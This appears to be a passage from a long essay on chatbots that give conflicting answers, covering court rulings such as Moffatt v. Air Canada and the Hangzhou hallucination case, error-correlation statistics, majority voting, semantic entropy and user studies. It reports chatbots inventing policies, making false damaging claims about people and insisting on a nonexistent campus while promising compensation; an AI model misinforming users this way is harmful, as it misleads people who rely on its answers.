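In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to another page on the same site, which said the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the request. An Air Canada representative later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

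These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts: the company owed the customer a duty of care, it made an untrue or misleading statement, it did so negligently, the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and the customer lost money as a result. The claim doesn't require the company to have said the opposite somewhere else. If the airline's policy had been the same but the linked page had never existed, the claim would still have had all five parts.

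Air Canada cited the page in its defence, arguing that Moffatt could have found the correct rule there. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the airline hadn't explained why the page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He noted the inconsistency and asked what it was reasonable for a customer to believe, and he didn't need to decide whether the airline had contradicted itself.

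The decision is best known for its remark about a separate legal entity. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Air Canada called the chatbot responsible for its own statements, but in the decision this is Rivers's description of a broader argument. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers observed that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity. He called it "a remarkable submission" and answered that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website", no different in this respect from a static page.

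Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal awarded damages for reliance on a false statement and did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a promise, although it set the amount at the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares. The decision is a limited guide to the tenants' case. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. Moffatt's question was also about the airline's own rules, where the case for treating an answer as the company's is strongest.

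### Can a chatbot's promise bind its provider?

A court in China reached a different result about a general-purpose chatbot. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked one about applying to a university, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right and, according to City News Service, added, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". It backed down only when he showed it the university's admissions information, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

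浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Chinese legal newspaper, gives the court's reasons for holding that the promise was not the provider's:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't act as the provider's messenger, agent or representative.
- The provider had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intentions.
- Ordinary social ideas and business practice gave Liang no reasonable basis for relying on a randomly generated promise.
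- Nothing showed that the provider had ever declared itself willing to be bound by what the model generated.

His claim that he had been misled also failed, because the provider had warned users about errors and taken the usual technical steps to reduce them, and Liang couldn't prove that he had lost anything. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, writing in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), dates the ruling to December 2025 and notes that the judgment itself wasn't public, while Gowling WLG, another firm, dates it to January 2026.

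The Hangzhou court's reasoning doesn't easily apply to a firm's own chatbot. A letting company that sets up a chatbot to explain its leases is using it to convey the company's position, and the court found no such use in Liang's case.

### Two German courts and one in Georgia

German courts have gone further towards treating output as the company's own speech. In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user of the social network X that much of the funding for Campact, a German campaigning association, came from the federal government. Campact denied this, and xAI offered no evidence. In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court temporarily banned xAI from repeating the claim. It held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account, and that users would take them seriously because Grok described its answers as based on facts.

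The case in LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court judgment, comes closest to the tenants' situation because the same search produced conflicting answers. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam". The AI summary above the results began with "yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced a different summary, which also began with "yes". By the time of the judgment, the summaries had changed again and said the publisher should not be confused with a dubious firm that appeared in similar contexts.

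The court treated the first two summaries as Google's own statements. They had their own wording and structure, and they linked the publisher to other companies in a way that none of the cited pages did. Google alone controlled the system that generated them. But when the court weighed Google's right to free expression, it said that an algorithm had produced the text and that the text didn't express anyone's conviction. So under German law, a statement can be a company's own even if nobody there believes it.

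Google argued that the offending text no longer appeared. The court replied that the summaries vary, that the old claims might come back, and that Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. The court therefore did not treat a later answer that said the opposite as a retraction of the first. It considered the change only in judging whether the false claims might return, and did not accuse Google of contradicting itself. Both German rulings are interim orders.

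In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia dismissed a claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. ABA Journal reports that the judge found neither negligence nor actual malice, the US term for knowing that a damaging statement is false or not caring whether it is.

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the claimants wanted different things. Liang wanted a promise enforced, Moffatt and Walters wanted compensation, and the German claimants wanted to stop false statements about them, a remedy that requires no proof of fault under German law. The courts disagree most clearly about how much it matters that users know chatbots make mistakes. In Hangzhou, this public awareness counted against Liang. In Munich, Google argued that sensible users know they shouldn't trust AI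 blindly, and the court answered that the chance to check a statement doesn't free its maker from liability.

### Two customers told opposite things

Suppose the letting company's chatbot tells one tenant that she can leave early for free and another that she can't, and the lease does charge a penalty. The first tenant moves out and gets a bill. On the reasoning in *Moffatt*, she may have a claim for what she lost by relying on the answer. The second tenant was told the truth and has no claim. The first tenant's claim depends on what the chatbot told her, how careful the company was and what she did next, so it would be just as strong if the second tenant had never asked. The second tenant's answer could help her show that the company hadn't tested its chatbot properly, but a second wrong answer could help her show that too.

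A company can even owe something to both customers. Say a shop's chatbot tells one customer that returns are free, and tells another that a return costs £5 but earns a £10 voucher. These accounts of the shop's policy can't both be true, but if the shop has to honour both, it can refund the first customer's postage and send the second a voucher. Incompatible statements can create obligations that the shop can easily meet together, because it can honour an answer without believing it.

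Conversely, if both tenants ignore the chatbot and ask a solicitor, nobody loses anything and the company probably owes nothing, but it has still given them opposite answers about its own lease.

Legal responsibility for a statement therefore doesn't determine who made it. A dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone. Similarly, Air Canada might have had to pay Moffatt whether the airline made the statement itself or merely failed to supervise the chatbot that did.

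Whether the company has contradicted itself depends on whether both answers were its own and still stand. The letting company's own chatbot seems comparable to two clerks. If one clerk says yes and the other says no, the company has contradicted itself, though neither clerk has. If the weights are the speaker, nearly every chatbot with enough users would contradict itself, which seemed a drawback of that view. The same result is no drawback when the company is the speaker, because it is common knowledge that large companies contradict themselves.

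A company, unlike the weights, can also retract an answer. In April 2025 a support chatbot at Cursor, which makes programming software, invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device. PYMNTS reports that the firm's co-founder, Michael Truell, wrote on Reddit "We have no such policy" and blamed an incorrect response from the chatbot. It is better to treat his post as a retraction than as a denial that Cursor had ever stated the rule, because if a company could undo any answer by disowning it, its answers would never commit it to anything. The post identified the false rule and came from someone with authority, but it was less effective at reaching everyone who had believed the rule, since the story had already spread.

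### What a disclaimer does

In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI warned that output may be inaccurate and that users shouldn't treat it as their only source of truth. It also said that incorrect output does not represent its views. In its consumer terms as of 2025, Anthropic similarly told users to confirm answers independently and said that outputs might be inconsistent with the company's views.

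A warning about mistakes gives users reason to rely less on a chatbot's answers, but the speaker is still committed to them. The warning even presupposes that the answers are claims, since only a claim can be mistaken. A surveyor who says "I could be wrong, but that wall is sound" has still told the buyer that the wall is sound, and has to explain herself when it falls down. Her warning affects how much the buyer should have relied on her word. The notices in Hangzhou worked in roughly this way, and they helped to show that the provider had been careful. In the Walters case, too, the journalist had seen disclaimers that some of ChatGPT's information might be wrong.

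In the sentence about its views, the company goes further and denies that it is the speaker. This is believable for a general-purpose chatbot, because OpenAI plainly has no view about most of the leases, rashes and essays that people ask ChatGPT about. It would be much less believable from the letting company. If that company invites tenants to ask its chatbot about their leases but says in small print that the answers are not its own, the two conflict, and tenants are entitled to go by the invitation.

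The tenant would not learn from either disclaimer that her neighbour may get the opposite answer. OpenAI did call machine learning probabilistic in its 2024 terms, but when it compared users' outputs, it warned that other users might receive similar ones.

Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to express uncertainty where it matters, and in its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for confidence that matches the evidence. An assistant that managed this would say "probably" to both tenants more often and would contradict itself less. But the developers are setting aims for individual answers, not promising that two sessions will agree.

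### Verdicts on Cases A to D

The table assumes that the letting company's chatbot answers questions about the company's own lease, and that the company has not corrected either answer.

| Case | The letting company, through its own chatbot | The developer of a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A: identical prompts | Yes, it told two tenants opposite things | No, it asserted neither answer |
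| B: different wordings | Yes, because the lease is the same for both | No |
| C: regenerated answer | Only if the first answer still stands | No |
| D: same conversation | Yes, even if the model changed in between | No, although the conversation may have contradicted itself |

Search summaries and chatbots that post in public fall between the two columns. They cover any subject, but the company publishes the text under its own name. If the German courts are right that such text is the company's own statement, Google said one thing about the publisher in January and the opposite some weeks later. A person who did that might only have changed her mind, but the court couldn't rule out that Google's earlier answer would return.

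## What can a user learn from conflicting answers?

Suppose the first tenant gets a yes and, before giving notice, asks her neighbour to put the same question to the same chatbot. The neighbour also gets a yes. Even if each conversation is a separate speaker, so that two advisers now agree, it would be a mistake to treat the second yes as a second opinion. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), compares a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

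The number of independent sources can differ from the number of speakers. When two people repeat the same rumour, the second adds no evidence. But if a surveyor measures a wall twice and her hand slips differently each time, the second measurement helps to correct the first. DebateLab@KIT calls the views that a model picks up from its training texts "hearsay", and two sessions of one model draw on the same hearsay.

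Two sessions can differ, unlike two copies of a newspaper, because each makes its own draw from the possible answers, with probabilities fixed by the weights and the prompt. A second session can therefore show that the first answer was a fluke. But if the weights favour the wrong answer, the second session will probably repeat it.

### How much is another session worth?

A hypothetical model answers yes-or-no questions about leases. On 60% of the questions, every session gives the right answer, and on 10%, every session gives the wrong one. On the other 30%, each session effectively answers at random. A single session is therefore right 75% of the time (0.60 + half of 0.30).

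Two sessions are both wrong on 17.5% of the questions, which is the 10% that every session gets wrong plus a quarter of the 30%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25). The correlation r puts this excess on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the sessions always err together:

r = (0.175 − 0.0625) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.6

We can use r to work out how many independent answers a set of correlated answers is worth. If the error in one answer has variance v, the average of n independent answers has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. That is the variance we would get from this many independent answers:

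n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.6, ten sessions are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent answers. A hundred are worth about 1.66, and no number of sessions is worth more than 1/r, about 1.67. Survey statisticians make the same correction when a sample includes several people from one household.

The formula assumes that all the answers are equally reliable and that every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. It describes how much an average varies, not the chance that a majority is right. The value of r depends on the questions as well as the model. On any single question, with the text held fixed, each session samples its answer independently. The errors are correlated only across many questions, because some questions are harder for the model than others.

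We can also calculate how much a user should trust the imaginary model's answer when she doesn't know which kind of question she has asked.

| What the user has seen | Chance that the answer is right | The same chance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75% | 75% |
| Two answers that agree | 79% | 90% |
| Ten answers that agree | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| Two answers that conflict | 50% for each | 50% for each |

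The neighbour's yes raises the first tenant's chance of being right by only four percentage points. Even a thousand matching answers would leave that chance at 86%, because for every six questions the model always gets right, there is one it always gets wrong.

### How strongly are errors correlated?

Most of the evidence compares different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions both missed,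 although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong together, so they are not values of r. They would also mean little for the lease question, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. In a third test, which comes closer to measuring r, twenty models rated how well CVs suited job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, ten models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. But any mistake in the human rating counts as an error for both models, so the true correlation may be lower.

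More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, yet all 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 of them did on six others.

None of these studies measures r between sessions of a single model. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite Wu and others (2024), who found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and that changing the temperature or the prompt doesn't fix this. Graham and colleagues' results also suggest that r is high on clear questions. Their models took the same position in all 20 runs on most questions, so any wrong position among these was repeated in every run. Sessions of one model share the same weights, in addition to everything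 that different models share, so their errors are probably more correlated than those of different models, except where sampling often changes the answer.

### Taking a vote

A user can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Wang and others introduced this method for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The software gives the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and the model reasons its way to an answer each time. The software then counts only the final answers. The idea is that different correct routes lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

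On an arithmetic problem, the right number can win with only three runs out of ten if the other seven each produce a different wrong number. On the lease question, all the mistakes go to the same wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half the vote. A majority of five sessions is right about 84% of the time if each session has a 70% chance of being right, but only about 16% of the time if each has a 30% chance. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a jury's majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the individual jurors already have toward the right or wrong answer.

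Taking a majority vote across sessions doesn't make the imaginary model more accurate. The vote can't change answers that never vary, and on the coin-toss questions the majority is as likely to be wrong as right, so a vote of any odd number of sessions is still right 75% of the time.

A vote among different models can be less accurate than one of them alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models' answers to questions about Colombian law. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the shortfall may be due to weaker models outvoting the best one, but if the errors had been independent, a vote among 15 reasonably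 accurate models should have easily beaten the best model.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

The other method uses repeated answers to decide when to distrust them. On the imaginary model's coin-toss questions, ten sessions almost never all agree. A user who discarded every question on which the sessions disagreed would keep about 70% of the questions and be right on 86% of those.

To do this with free text, software has to tell a change of answer from a change of wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) have the model answer the same question ten times. Another model then groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question (mutual entailment). "You can go early for free" and "Yes, there's no penalty" belong in one group. "Yes, if you give two months' notice" doesn't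 belong with them, because they imply it but it doesn't imply them.

The spread of the groups is their semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, the same measure that Graham and colleagues used for positions. Suppose ten sessions answer the lease question like this:

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can leave early without a penalty | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| She can't leave early without a penalty | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
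| She can if she gives two months' notice | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| All answers | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

An entropy of 0.90 corresponds to about 2.5 equally common meanings (e to the power 0.90). If we had counted ten different wordings as ten different answers, the entropy would have been 2.30, even if all ten had meant yes.

Semantic entropy measures differences in meaning, even between compatible answers. The conditional yes raises the entropy although it is compatible with the plain yes. If we count the two as one answer, the entropy falls to 0.61. Farquhar and colleagues report the same problem with the launch date of a television service. Some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998", and the method wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

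They tested the method on trivia, science and simple mathematics, with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 79% of the time with semantic entropy, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings and 50% for guessing. The method is designed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar one.

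If the lease does charge a penalty but all ten sessions answer that it doesn't, the vote is ten to nil and the entropy is zero, just as if all ten were right. Both methods use only the answers, so neither can distinguish the two cases. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't suited to errors that a model has learned from its training data.

Their models date from 2023, when arbitrary errors seem to have been common. If newer models give steadier answers, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that repeating the question can't reveal. A high score also doesn't show why the answers differ. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which proposes a later method of this kind, takes incompatible samples to show that the model has no stable belief, but one uncertain opinion could produce them too.

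The basic method also uses the same prompt each time, so it can miss an inconsistency like model Y's, where the answer depended mostly on the wording. If Y were given the first wording ten times, there would be about a 60% chance that all ten answers were yes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rephrasing the question.

### What people do when they see a conflict

Both methods need software that collects the answers. People who compare answers for themselves react in less predictable ways.

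In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three short passages answering the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers attributed all of them to one AI assistant, Infomigo. Participants gave their own answer first, then read the passages, answered questions about them and rated the assistant's ability.

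People who saw conflicting passages rated the assistant slightly lower, by about 0.16 standard deviations. They also did slightly better on the comprehension questions when there were two passages, but not when there were three. With three, some seem to have gone with the majority. One said they were confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

Of the 19 people who first gave the right answer and then read only wrong passages, and so saw no conflict, 18 switched to the wrong answer. When three passages split two to one, people whose first answer differed from the majority switched to the majority answer 70% of the time (38 of 54). But the final question was part of a comprehension test, so some people may have been reporting what the passages claimed instead of what they now believed.

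In their comments, most participants treated the conflict as a failing of the assistant. Some thought it could "get confused", while others supposed it was drawing on a database. Few of these explanations describe anything like sampling. Participants had been told that one assistant wrote everything, so their comments don't show whether they would have assumed this without being told.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied conflicts inside a single reply, which are closer to Case D. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an imaginary system called Theta. Some of its wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One claimed that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.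 People agreed with Theta's wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers hadn't assigned the inconsistencies at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

So most people accepted the wrong answer even when the reply contained the evidence against it. Doubt doesn't always improve accuracy. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also used a system called Theta. When Theta was inconsistent, people were less confident in their own answers (4.68 against 5.24) and thought its justifications were worse, but they were no more accurate.

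Before their main experiment, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people question ChatGPT over several messages. One participant trusted it less because it didn't answer simple questions consistently. Some became more confident after ChatGPT repeated an answer. But a repeated answer in one conversation is even weaker evidence than a matching answer from another session, because the model's input includes its earlier answer.

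### When nobody sees the conflict

Users usually see only one of the answers. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in new conversations, with varied wording, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, as in Case B. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 people one of these answers and asked them to judge a dilemma about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In one version, the only way to save the five was to push a stranger off a bridge. In the other, it was to switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person.

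In both versions, people tended to follow whichever advice they got. The advice had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human-sounding "moral advisor". Yet 80% said they would have reached the same verdict without it. The analysis covers only the 767 people who later correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, and they may have paid more attention to the advice than the other participants did.

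Ikeda (2024) followed this up with two studies of 1,925 people in total, reported in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*. ChatGPT's advice again influenced people about as much as expert advice did, including on some non-moral decisions, though it didn't affect every decision.

### Would people say that one speaker gave both answers?

None of these experiments was designed to test whether people think conflicting answers come from one speaker or several. Lee and colleagues specified the source by naming a single assistant. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also specified it, presenting its advice as coming from a panel of several AIs. It asked participants about pressure to conform and how useful the advice was, but it counted following the panel's majority as reliance. Krügel and colleagues did not show any participant conflicting answers.

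An experiment could test this with two fixed answers to the lease question. Every participant would read the same words, and only the description of where they came from would change. It would need to vary the speaker and the source separately:

| | Both answers come from one model | The answers come from two unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| One named assistant | "Ada answered in two separate chats" | "Ada uses a different model in each chat" |
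| Two named assistants | "Ada and Ben run on the same model" | "Ada and Ben run on different models" |

Half of the participants in each group would see two answers that agree, and half would see a yes and a no. Those who saw the conflict would first describe what had happened in their own words, before reading any questions that might influence their description. They would then say whether one assistant had contradicted itself or two assistants had disagreed, and who, if anyone, should correct the wrong answer. Those who saw agreement would estimate the chance that the answer was right. Everyone would also rate a third answer from Ada on an unrelated subject, to measure how much doubt carries over.

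If people judge evidence well, two matching answers from one model should persuade them equally whether the answers are presented as coming from one assistant or two. If naming two assistants Ada and Ben makes the same answers more convincing, people are mistaking a second speaker for a second source. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 50% and 60% of people calling the conflict a self-contradiction.

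*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) recommends something similar for an AI adviser that can show separate assessments based on different kinds of input. Showing the assessments made people follow the advice more when the assessments agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. To find out why agreement persuades people, the paper proposes varying how independent the sources are, how many of them agree and whether agreement predicts a correct answer, but not how many speakers there are.

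The results would show what users assume when they complain that "it" told them two different things, but not how many speakers there are, except perhaps on Mallory's view, where the number depends on what users imagine.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the speaker

At least one of the tenants' answers is wrong, whether they came from one speaker or two, and the conflict is a reason to doubt both. Two sessions of one model share their weights, so a mistake in one is evidence against the other even if they are separate speakers. It is weaker evidence if the service sent the two questions to unrelated models. Its strength depends on how much the answers' sources have in common, and a user can ask about that without first deciding who spoke. The conflict is also weaker evidence about answers on other subjects. The imaginary model tosses a coin on 30% of lease questions and never errs on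 60%, so a conflict on one question shows little about its answer to the next.

Agreement between answers is less trustworthy than it seems. The tenant could learn more from a second answer by rewording the question instead of regenerating the reply, and then trying a model from another company. But a model asked to check the first answer may rate it too highly. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct.

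The tenants can learn more from the chatbot's reasons than from counting its yeses and noes. Each answer cited a clause, so they know which two clauses to read. If clause 9 sets a fee of two months' rent for leaving early, the fee applies no matter how many sessions overlooked it. If the clauses are still unclear, the tenants can ask the landlord, who would charge any penalty, to confirm in writing that they may leave without one.
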